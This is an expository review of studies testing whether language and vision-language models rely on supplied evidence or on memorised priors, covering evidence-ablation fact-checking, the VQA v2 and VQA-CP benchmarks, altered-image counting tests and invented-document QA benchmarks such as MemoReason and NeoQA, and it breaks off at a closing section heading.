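Recent fact-checking systems often use general-purpose language models, which contain far more knowledge about the world than BERT did. These models may answer from this knowledge even when given the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing the evidence a model cites as the basis for its answer.

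The model receives a claim and a set of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it. Deng and colleagues delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds. They use only claims that the full evidence supports or refutes, so a model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the relevant sentences are gone. Their measure of immediate sensitivity is

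1 − (accuracy after the first removal / accuracy with all the evidence)

where accuracy always means agreement with the original verdict. A low accuracy after removal is therefore good. The figures below convert their FEVER results back into accuracies.

| Model | All evidence | After one removal | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
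| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fact-checking training | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained with evidence removed | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Three of the four models lost more than half of their correct verdicts after one removal, and Gemini and Qwen had almost none left after four. For most of the models, these results don't support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on their parametric knowledge than on the evidence. Llama and GPT-4o-mini do seem to answer from memory in a substantial minority of cases.

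Some verdicts that survived the first removal still don't come from memory, because a document can contain several sentences that settle a claim. The four models cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators marked as evidence, so about a third of that evidence remained in the next round. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that leftover evidence can make a correct verdict look like recall.

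The most striking result is in the fifth row of the table, where ordinary training raised accuracy to 96% but removing the evidence hardly changed the model's answers. However, Deng and colleagues had excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so this training never gave the model a reason to use that answer. It may have learned always to choose between "supports" and "refutes", whatever it was given.

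Deng and colleagues trained the Llama model in the last row on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the usual verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the correct answer. It abstains almost perfectly when the evidence is missing. But a model could learn to check whether a relevant sentence is present and, if it is, answer from memory. Replacing the evidence with opposite evidence can expose this shortcut, while removing the evidence can't. A model using it would say "not enough information" when the sentence about Magic Johnson's 13 seasons is removed, but would still say that Johnson played for the Lakers if the sentence named the Giants instead.

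### What the model believed beforehand

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) use false evidence. To find out what each model already believes, they first ask it for a verdict on each claim several times without any evidence. If the verdict is always the same, they count the model as confident, and otherwise as uncertain. They also record whether the verdict is correct, which gives four groups of claims for each model.

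The model receives fabricated evidence when its belief is true and accurate evidence when its belief is false. GPT-4o produced the fabricated evidence by altering the accurate evidence, either replacing key details or changing the meaning more broadly.

| Model | Kept a confident true belief despite fabricated evidence | Corrected a confident false belief | Corrected an uncertain false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
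| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% | 47.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.6% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% | 40.2% |

A model that always followed the evidence would score 0%, 100% and 100%, and one that always ignored it would score 100%, 0% and 0%. No model came close to either pattern. Every model corrected uncertain errors more often than confident ones, though for Mistral the difference is tiny. Mistral's figures are also doubtful, because it was right about only 15% of the claims without evidence, while guessing at random between the two verdicts would get about half right.

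Oddly, GPT-4o-mini gave up confident true beliefs 60% of the time when the evidence was fabricated, but gave up confident false ones only 25% of the time when the evidence was accurate. The fabricated evidence may have been easier to follow, because GPT-4o wrote it to contradict the original, whereas the accurate evidence came from real fact-checks, which can require some inference. The claims a model gets wrong are also likely to be harder. Giving both kinds of evidence for every claim, as in the symmetric test set, would help separate these explanations.

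Sun and colleagues also tested 3,995 claims about events after the models' training, all of which the models got wrong without evidence. Llama corrected 95% of its confident errors, and the researchers suggest that models generally accept new information more readily than they revise old beliefs. But all 3,995 claims are true, so a model that answers "true" whenever it receives any evidence would correct every error, regardless of what the evidence said.

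Neither study provides much evidence about the strongest current models, because nearly all the models in both are small or several generations old, and size seems to matter. On Sun and colleagues' summary score, which rewards both keeping true beliefs and correcting false ones, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored −0.66 and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.50.

### Is it a fault to keep a true belief?

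Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps a true belief despite fabricated evidence, but on the symmetric test set this is a failure, because the verdict should follow the evidence even when the evidence is fictional. For example, a model loses a point if it labels as true the claim that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers when the evidence it is given contradicts it.

The two standards differ because "Is this claim right?" can mean either "Is it true?" or "Does the passage support it?" For the second question, the model's beliefs about Johnson are irrelevant, and sticking to them is a mistake. A test of evidence use should ask the second question and make that clear in its instructions. Otherwise, a model that distrusts a false passage will look the same as one that never read it.

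If the question is whether the claim is true, a model should weigh the passage against what it already knows. Bayes' rule says how:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose a model assigns a claim a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, and then finds a contradicting passage that is four times as likely to exist if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 4.75 to 1, so the probability should still be about 83%. Rejecting the claim because of one doubtful web page would therefore be a fault in a fact-checker.

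How strongly a model should resist contrary evidence depends on how often its confident verdicts are correct. In the study by Sun and colleagues, about 65% of DeepSeek's confident verdicts were correct without evidence, compared with 89% of Qwen's. At 65%, the odds that a verdict is correct are less than 2 to 1, so contrary evidence from even a moderately reliable source should change it. Qwen had much better reason to keep its confident verdicts, but it kept only 51% of the correct ones, while DeepSeek kept 72%.

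## Visual questions: paired images, shifted answers and altered objects

In the 2010s, the standard test of whether models could answer questions about photos was the VQA (visual question answering) dataset. Its answers were easy to guess from the question alone. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%, because people had written the questions while looking at the photos and rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless it was in the picture.

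To test whether models use the image, researchers have made the obvious guess wrong by finding a second photo for each question, changing which answers are common, or altering the object in the picture.

### A second photo for each question

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) looked for pairs of similar photos for which the same question has different answers. The answers had to vary for each individual question because, even if yes and no were equally common across the whole dataset, a model could still learn that the answer to "Is there a clock" is nearly always yes.

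For each photo, an image-recognition network found the 24 most similar photos in the collection. A worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, "What is the woman doing?" needs a photo with a woman in it. Ten other people then answered the question about the new photo, and their most common answer was treated as the correct one. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of question and image.

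MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA contest, scored 60.4% on the original questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. A model that received only the question fell by about as much, from 48.2% to 41.4%. Both models could guess fewer answers from the question alone, and MCB's lead stayed at 12 to 13 points, so the new photos were probably not much harder to interpret. Training both models on the balanced data widened the lead to 16 points, or to 15 when the training set was no larger than the original.

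Goyal and colleagues also counted how often a model answered correctly for both photos in a pair. HieCoAtt, another leading model, did so for 13.5% of pairs after training on the original data, and gave the same answer for both photos in 59.9%. After training on the balanced data, it answered correctly for both photos in 17.7% of pairs and gave the same answer in 49.4%. HieCoAtt was using the photos, since its answer often changed with them, but seldom well enough to get both right.

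The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the original questions, workers found no suitable photo among the 24, sometimes because any other answer would be rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. These questions stayed in the dataset with one photo each, so the balancing missed some of the strongest priors. In about 9% of cases, the new photo turned out to have the same answer as the old one.

Suppose someone made a table with the best single answer to each question. Out of 100 original questions, 22 have one photo and 78 have two, which makes 178 items. The table gives the right answer for all 22 unpaired items, for one item in each of the about 71 pairs with different answers, and for both items in each of the about 7 pairs with the same answer. That is 107 out of 178, or 60%. It would be 50% if every question had two photos with different answers.

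A real question-only model does worse than this because it has to answer questions it hasn't seen. It still scored 44% overall on the official test and 67% on yes/no questions. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) points out that the common answers in VQA v2's training data are also common in its test data, so a model still benefits from learning them.

### Changing which answers are common

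Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the same data so that the common answers in training would be wrong in the test. They grouped questions by their opening words and their correct answer. For example, questions beginning "What color is the" formed one group if the answer was "white" and another if it was "black". They put each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test. The new dataset is called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is tennis in training and skiing in the test.

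The test uses the same kinds of photos as training, and it was built so that nearly all the words in its questions also occur in training. A model that recognises black objects should therefore still be able to answer "black", even if most of the objects it was asked about in training were white.

MCB scored 59.7% on VQA v2 but 36.3% on VQA-CP v2. On yes/no questions, it fell from 77.9% to 41.0%. A model that couldn't interpret the photos and guessed at random would get about half of these questions right, so the lower score suggests that MCB relied on answers it had learned in training, which were often wrong on the test.

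An example shows how such a test works and how it can go wrong. Suppose 80% of the training answers to questions that begin with "Is the" are yes, and 80% of the test answers are no. A model correctly answers half of the questions from the image and says yes to the rest.

- On questions like those in training, it scores 50% + (50% × 0.8) = 90%.
- On the reversed test, it scores 50% + (50% × 0.2) = 60%.

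The drop correctly shows that the model often guesses. But a second model that ignores the image and always answers "no" would score 80% on the reversed test, much higher than the first model.

### Answering backwards

By 2020, researchers had published a series of methods that raised scores on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that a method could get high scores there just by answering backwards. They wrote a program that ignores the image and reads only the first few words of the question. It then picks an answer at random, favouring those that were less common in training:

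P(answer) ∝ 1 / (share of training questions of that type with that answer)

The program leaves out answers that were extremely rare in training, since they would otherwise dominate. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on questions about numbers. The best published methods in the comparison scored 73% and 31%.

| Method | Yes/no, reversed test | Numbers, reversed test | Other answers, reversed test | Yes/no, questions like those in training |
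|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 79.5% |
| Same model, barred from giving its top answer | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 44.1% |
| Random answers with reversed odds | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 55.4% |

In the second row, Teney and colleagues made the ordinary model give its second choice, which for a yes/no question is usually the opposite answer. Its accuracy on these questions nearly doubled, although it had become no better at understanding images.

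The published methods were less blatant. Many penalised a model during training for depending on the question, typically by using a second model that saw only the question. Such a penalty can overcorrect, making the model prefer answers that were rare in training.

Two common practices made this worse. VQA-CP has no validation set for choosing a method's settings, so most researchers chose them using test scores, which favored the settings that best reversed the answers. To check that a method hadn't damaged ordinary performance, they trained a new copy of the model on VQA v2. But yes and no are about equally common answers there, so the copy had little to reverse and the damage hardly showed.

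Teney and colleagues measured how much this hides using a simple penalty they devised, which discourages a model from giving the right answer when it gets the wrong image. When they chose the penalty's strength on the test set, their model scored 55.4% on VQA-CP, higher than every published method in the comparison. On questions held out from its training data, it scored 54.2%, while a model without the penalty scored 64.7%. When they retrained both models on VQA v2, the difference between them was less than three points.

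They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of question and concentrating on questions whose answers aren't yes, no or a number, because guessing backwards rarely succeeds when there are a thousand possible answers. They also suggest that future benchmarks change the answers in several ways, so that researchers can't design a method around just one.

If a test reverses the usual answers according to a known rule, a model can pass by learning the rule instead of using the images. Properly balanced pairs don't have this weakness, because a model that ignores the images gets one of the two photos wrong even if it reverses its usual answer.

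### Five-legged animals

Goyal and colleagues searched for suitable photos because they couldn't easily edit real ones. Image generators have since made editing easy. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues used an image generator to give 91 animals an extra leg, so that birds had three and mammals had five, and discarded pictures in which the legs were unclear. They also altered logos, flags and other familiar things, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

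Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all correctly answered every question about a set of 66 unaltered images. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17%.

| Subject | Alteration | Correct | Gave the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | Changed number of stripes, circles or points | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
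| Chess and xiangqi | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Lines or shapes that really do differ | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The 17% average slightly overstates the models' performance because it includes the illusions. These have yes/no questions, and half of the images are the original illusions, for which the well-known answer is right. The average for the other six subjects is 11%.

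Vo and colleagues also asked the models whether the usual description was true, for example "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Across the seven subjects, the models were right about only 25% of the altered images. GPT-5, which came out later, averaged 31% on the counting questions. It got 85% right on the chess and xiangqi boards but only 5% on the animals.

The perfect scores on unaltered images show that the models had learned the usual counts, but not that they could count, because a model that has learned that dogs have four legs can answer without using the image.

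The animal pictures are also predictable, since each animal has exactly one extra leg. In a follow-up experiment, Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. But 68 of the 91 animals had five legs, so a model that always answered "five" would have scored 75% without looking at the pictures.

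### CounterCount and newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses more varied alterations. It has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, including a rabbit with four ears, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg, so a model can no longer do well by adding one to the usual number.

The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the altered images, at 64.6%.

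These scores are much higher than those in the earlier study, but they don't show that models have improved. The images are different, and many of the changes are easier to spot than one extra leg. The questions also had four answer options, and the researchers used a formula to choose the wrong ones. As a result, when the image has extra parts, the right answer is usually the second-highest number. The models don't seem to have relied on this pattern, because they still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

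Alzahrani and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning for these tests. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. They did not turn it on for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, or test stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the best current systems may do considerably better.

### Ignoring the extra leg or failing to see it

A model can also miscount because its visual perception is poor. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports on BabyVision, a test in which the best model correctly counted 3D blocks 20.5% of the time, compared with 100% for people. These errors can't come from recalling the usual number of blocks, because there isn't one, so a low score on altered images is not enough to show that a model relied on its prior.

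In *CounterCount*, 77% of the errors on altered images were the usual count. Random errors would have landed on it about a third of the time, since each question had three wrong options. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models mostly favour prior knowledge over what they see, rather than simply failing to count. But a model that never noticed an added fifth leg would also answer "four". The errors show that the answers came from the prior, but not whether the model had seen anything that contradicted it.

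Testing people on the same pictures can at least rule out that the pictures are unclear. In the study by Vo and colleagues, people who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. People scored 97.5% on *CounterCount*, but that figure is based on majority votes of 25 people, so it doesn't show individual mistakes.

Vo and colleagues tested what LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, detects in images by training a simple classifier on the output of its vision component. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time, but the full model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones. The researchers conclude that the model's language component overrides what its vision component detects.

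That may be right, but the classifier could have learned to detect traces of editing instead of extra legs. The full model was also only 66% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, where guessing would get 50%. Rectangles don't come in a usual number, so this model counts poorly even without a prior to mislead it.

Another approach is to weaken the prior without changing the counted parts. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of expected answers fell from 76% to 35%. However, a plain background might also help a model with poor visual perception.

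*CounterCount* includes several such experiments:

- Replacing a name like "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture is enough to trigger the usual answer.
- Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points.
- Warning the models that some images were altered also raised it by 4.3 points.
- Making the open models give more weight to the counted parts raised it by 3.3 points, using the best of 12 settings for each model.

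The last result suggests that the models already had some visual information that they weren't using. But all these gains are small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images. Either the models still rely on the prior after all these treatments, or something else causes much of the gap.

Showing models the ordinary image for comparison doesn't solve the problem either. *Seeing What Is Actually There*, a benchmark from July 2026, tested this by giving models the original and altered images together. On the counting questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from about 15% to 27%, but it still gave the usual answer 73% of the time. Across five kinds of image, the comparison raised accuracy by an average of 8 points for GPT-5 and less than 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

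Some results do point to poor counting. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini the same examples and hint as GPT-4.1, the share of its answers that gave the usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%. But only 8% of its answers were correct, so it usually miscounted the legs even when it didn't give the usual number.

In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered images falls from 69% when there are two parts to count to 20% when there are seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary images doesn't show this decline, which would make sense if models remember the usual counts and need to count only when something has changed. Models also do worse when parts are removed, giving the usual count for about two thirds of those images, compared with 22% to 36% of images with parts added, perhaps because a missing leg is harder to notice than an extra one.

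Training can help, but the benefit may be narrow. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that got none of the altered animals right. After training on simple drawings of birds and normally four-legged animals, drawn with varying numbers of legs, they got 22% to 35% right, depending on the model and training method. They improved much less on other altered objects.

Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters, scored far higher on the altered animals, at 74%. Its counting tool marks the position of each item it finds, and Vo and colleagues counted the marks. The model never had to output a number, so it had less chance to repeat a memorized one.

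## Documents: replacing real facts with invented ones

Changing a name throughout a text is much easier than adding a leg to an animal in a photo. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) replaced names in passages to test whether question-answering models rely on the passages they receive. One question asked whom the US fought in the First World War, and the passage explained that the US declared war on Germany in 1917. When the researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", the model still answered "Germany".

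### Counting the old answers

This method, *entity substitution*, replaces the answer wherever it appears in the passage, usually with something of the same type, such as another person, place or date. Longpre and colleagues applied it to Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people had typed into Google. They trained T5, a language model, to answer from a question and a passage, and kept only the questions that it got right with the original passage. They then made the swap and counted how often the model gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. From these counts they calculated the *memorisation ratio*:

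Memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 20% of the questions, the substitute to 50% and other answers to 30%, its ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

T5's ratio was about 30% on questions from its own training data, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. The ratio also rose with model size. On the training questions, it was under 15% for the smallest version of T5 (60 million parameters) and at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

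The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and these were common. When a passage was edited to give "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model answered "the oiled bird". Some of these errors probably came from the editing. As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". These edits made nothing in the passage false, but the model still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time.

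*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mean the model had nothing to recall. Keeping only the questions that T5 first got right doesn't solve this, because T5 may have found those answers in the passage. The 1.5% therefore doesn't show that T5 would follow a passage that contradicted an answer it could recall. To find that out, testers would first have to ask T5 the questions without a passage, as Sun and colleagues did with claims.

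T5 may have learned to rely less on passages during training, because the search program that supplied them did not always find ones containing the answer. Its memorisation ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues deliberately trained it on less relevant passages, and fell when they used passages that always contained the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on another dataset for a model trained with several passages per question. A high ratio is therefore partly a result of training.

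### False facts and invented worlds

The Taiwan passage contains a false statement about a real war, so it creates a knowledge conflict for any model that has learned about the war. A tester can avoid the conflict by inventing everything in the passage. A passage about the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 contradicts nothing a model has learned, because Velanthor does not exist.

A false fact about a real thing tests whether the model follows its memory or the document when they disagree. An invented world tests how well the model can work from a document when it has no relevant facts to recall, so a wrong answer about Velanthor can't be the result of remembering the true date.

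Conflicts are especially difficult when a model has to disregard one fact but still use others. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", the model must disregard the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

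Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on similar questions about cause and effect, where guessing would score 50%. The models scored 90% to 100% when the premise repeated something they knew, such as that heavy rain causes flooding. They scored 60% to 75% when the premise added something new. In one example, the premise was that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, the models scored about 50%, but some of the questions in this group are debatable. For example, given the premise that heavy rain causes deserts to expand, the models had to judge whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended answer is presumably yes, but someone could reasonably object that cacti grow poorly in heavy rain.

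### How MemoReason invents a document

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked in *MemoReason* whether models reason better about familiar things. They took the introductions of 100 texts, mostly from Wikipedia, on well-known subjects such as the Apollo program and Toyota. They marked the names, numbers and dates in each introduction to make a template, then filled each template with invented details ten times.

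Each template has rules that keep the invented versions coherent. If the original reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order, and numbers must stay fairly close to the originals to avoid implausible values, such as a person living to 800. The researchers also reworded descriptions that would identify the original subject. For example, calling an invented runner "the greatest sprinter" would contradict what a model learned in training about a real one.

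Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the markings, rules, questions and invented names. Checking its work took fifteen people about 200 hours, and they had to intervene in almost half of the questions and answers. The researchers also searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the invented names didn't belong to anything real.

Every document has 12 questions, three of each of these kinds:

- looking up a fact stated in the text
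- doing arithmetic with its numbers
- working out something about dates or durations
- drawing some other inference

Within each kind, the invented details change the answer to one question but not to another. The document doesn't answer the third question, so the correct response is "Cannot be determined". A model that fills gaps from memory would get this third question wrong on the real document.

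### Lower scores on invented documents

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models on the 1,200 real questions and 12,000 invented ones. All nine scored lower on the invented documents. The table shows seven of the models. Its last two columns cover only questions whose answers change, and "reasoning" means everything except looking up a fact.

| Model | Real documents | Invented documents | Drop on reasoning questions | Drop on look-up questions |
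|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 points | 3.1 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 7.8 | 6.0 |

*MemoReason*'s abstract reports drops of up to 15.7%. The 15.7% figure is for a small model, OLMo-3 7B Instruct, on inference questions whose answers change. Each document has only one such question, so the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 24.8 points). The drops of 6.5 to 8.1 points on all reasoning questions with changing answers are better evidence because they are statistically significant for all nine models.

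Overall scores dropped by only 1.3 to 5.3 points, because scores on the other questions changed less. When the answer stayed the same, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions about invented documents. Scores on questions that the document doesn't answer showed no clear pattern. But even a small drop can matter for a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate nearly doubled, from 4.3% on real documents to 7.7% on invented ones.

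### What the wrong answers rule out

One explanation is that models skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer. If they also did this with invented documents, their wrong answers would often match the correct answers to the original questions. Tighidet and colleagues report that this rarely happened, at rates of 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions.

Those rates are lower than the share of wrong answers that matched the original answer, because they are averages over all the questions, and a question that a model never got wrong counts as zero. The published counts still set an upper limit on that share, because each question has only ten invented versions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of 2.0% over 300 questions means that at most about 60 of its 325 wrong answers, or 19%, could have matched the original answer. The limit is lower for the other eight models, and only 3% for OLMo-3 7B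 Think. Most of the errors must therefore have some other cause, so the researchers' conclusion still holds.

In one published error, OLMo-3 7B Instruct was asked how many years passed between Velanthor's liberation and the creation of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council. The text gives the dates as 1938 and 1949, so the answer is 11, but the model answered 9. The template is apparently based on the article about France, which was liberated in 1944, 14 years before the Fifth Republic. The model probably subtracted wrong, since recalling the French answer would have given 14.

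Memory could still help with the real documents. A model that learned French history in training can answer the original question correctly even if it misreads the text or gets the subtraction wrong. Memory wouldn't lead it to answer 14 when the question is about Velanthor, so its errors there wouldn't show that it had used memory on the original question. Asking the real questions without the documents would show how much memory could have helped.

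Tighidet and colleagues partly addressed this problem by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The model then had a familiar name to prompt its memory and a document that contradicted what it remembered. Calculated the same way, the rate of original answers in four models was still only 2.0% to 3.2%. This makes simple recall less likely as the main explanation, though memory may still have affected the reasoning.

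Models may also do worse because strange names like "Tarvien Molquesp" are harder to keep track of, or because the invented texts are slightly less coherent. GPT-OSS 120B lost about as much on questions that only required looking up a fact, so the problem isn't confined to reasoning. It would be useful to know whether people also do worse on the invented versions.

Tighidet and colleagues found no clear relationship between how common a name was in OLMo-3 7B Think's training data and how much the model's performance dropped when the name was replaced. This counts against the simple explanation that models do better on real documents because the names are familiar, which predicts larger drops for more common names. But all the documents are about well-known subjects, so the names may not have varied enough in familiarity to show a relationship.

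The researchers also replaced only some of the details, creating documents that mix real and invented facts. In six of the seven models they tested this way, accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the details were invented, and recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points when all of them were. We would expect this if conflicts with memory add some difficulty of their own, but the recovery is small enough that it could be due to chance.

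### Comparing like with like

*MemoReason* keeps the task the same for real and invented documents, which earlier studies often failed to do. A model may score higher on real documents than on a separate set of invented ones because the invented set has harder questions. Tighidet and colleagues call this the problem of *task parity*, and their main example is *CofCA*, a benchmark of multi-step questions.

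In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model change the names and other key words in 300 Wikipedia passages, translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording, and generated new questions. GPT-4 answered 53.1% of the two-step questions exactly right, compared with 69.9% on HotpotQA, an existing dataset with real passages. Wu and colleagues took such gaps as evidence that models had relied on memory. Tighidet and colleagues object that the gap could come entirely from differences between the two sets of questions.

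The objection is right about this comparison, but *CofCA* also contains a better one. Wu and colleagues took another 300 passages from HotpotQA and tested models only on two-step questions after each stage of the rewriting. GPT-4 scored 71.4% on the originals, 65.6% after they replaced the key words and 63.5% after the translation. The total drop of about 8 points is less than half of the 17-point gap in the main comparison, which suggests that much of that gap came from the questions. The second comparison may still be imperfect, since new facts can also require new questions.

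For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired a company whose writers produced nearly 18,000 articles about invented people and events, with five questions each. The people who wrote the questions saw only a summary of the article, so about a fifth of the questions have no answer in it. All 18 models scored lower on these articles than on TriviaQA, which uses real articles. The researchers suggest that models may be relying on memory, but the scores may also differ because different people wrote the two sets of questions for different kinds of text.

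The comparison of scores with and without the articles is more convincing. Without the articles, the models did almost as well on TriviaQA as before, and the GPT models did slightly better. On *RepLiQA*, removing the articles made the scores very low. The models therefore mostly needed the articles to answer *RepLiQA*'s questions, but not TriviaQA's.

A dataset of invented facts can stop working as a test after it is published, because developers may train new models on it. Monteiro and colleagues tried to delay this by releasing their articles in five parts, but the release schedule ended in June 2025. Recent news, which testers sometimes use instead of invented facts, has the same problem. The templates in *MemoReason* are less vulnerable because anyone can fill them with new details.

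*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) keeps the questions from an existing dataset, MuSiQue, and changes the facts needed to answer them. One question in the paper asks who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The method would keep the film but replace the company and its founder with invented ones. It also rewrites the supporting paragraphs to match and adds others that lead to wrong answers.

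Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 59.1% of the questions exactly right with the real paragraphs, 50.9% with the altered ones and 47.7% with the misleading paragraphs added. If the two changes had only been tested together, the whole 11-point drop would have been attributed to the invented facts. The paper's main results list 44.3% for Gemini on the full benchmark, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, which leaves some uncertainty. The rewriting also changed sentence structure, so the passages are less closely matched than those in *MemoReason*. Because the film is real, the altered paragraphs can conflict with what a model remembers, and that conflict may have caused the drop.

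When Yun and colleagues removed the paragraphs, the two models they tested got no questions exactly right, which shows that models need the paragraphs to pass the test. The models may still have had prior beliefs about the answers, since a model that gave the real founder's name instead of the invented one would also score zero.

### Taking away one article

Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) change the evidence in *NeoQA*, so they don't need real documents for comparison. They had GPT-4o invent 15 series of events and write news articles and questions about them. Each question appears with all the articles and again with a necessary one missing. In the second case, the right answer is that the question is unanswerable.

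In one example, an article reports that Selvia Renek wrote an investigative piece that spread online under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. Another reports that Renek questioned whether a certification program would be "robust enough" to solve systemic problems. The question is what the author of the investigative piece questioned about the program. Without the first article, nothing identifies Renek as the author, so a model that relies only on the evidence should decline to answer.

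Models often answered such questions anyway. On questions that combine two facts like this, the largest model in the main experiment, Qwen2.5 32B, was right 79% of the time with all the articles. With one missing, it recognised that the question was unanswerable only 42% of the time. When the missing fact was the one that connected the question to the answer, as in the Renek example, 70% to 91% of the models' errors came from giving the answer that would have been right with all the articles. Memory can't explain this, since Renek doesn't exist. The models probably guessed by matching the question to the most similar sentence they could find.

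*NeoQA* also shows that inventing the facts doesn't guarantee that a test requires its evidence. When Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of four-option questions without the articles, it got 53.6% of the two-fact questions right, about twice the 25% expected from guessing, but only 24.4% of the questions about how much time had passed. The researchers found no obvious clues in the questions it got right. They suspect that the model could recognise likely answers because a closely related model, GPT-4o, had written them. Models in *CRiT-QA* had no answer options, which probably helps explain why they scored zero without the paragraphs.

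### Should a model believe a false document?

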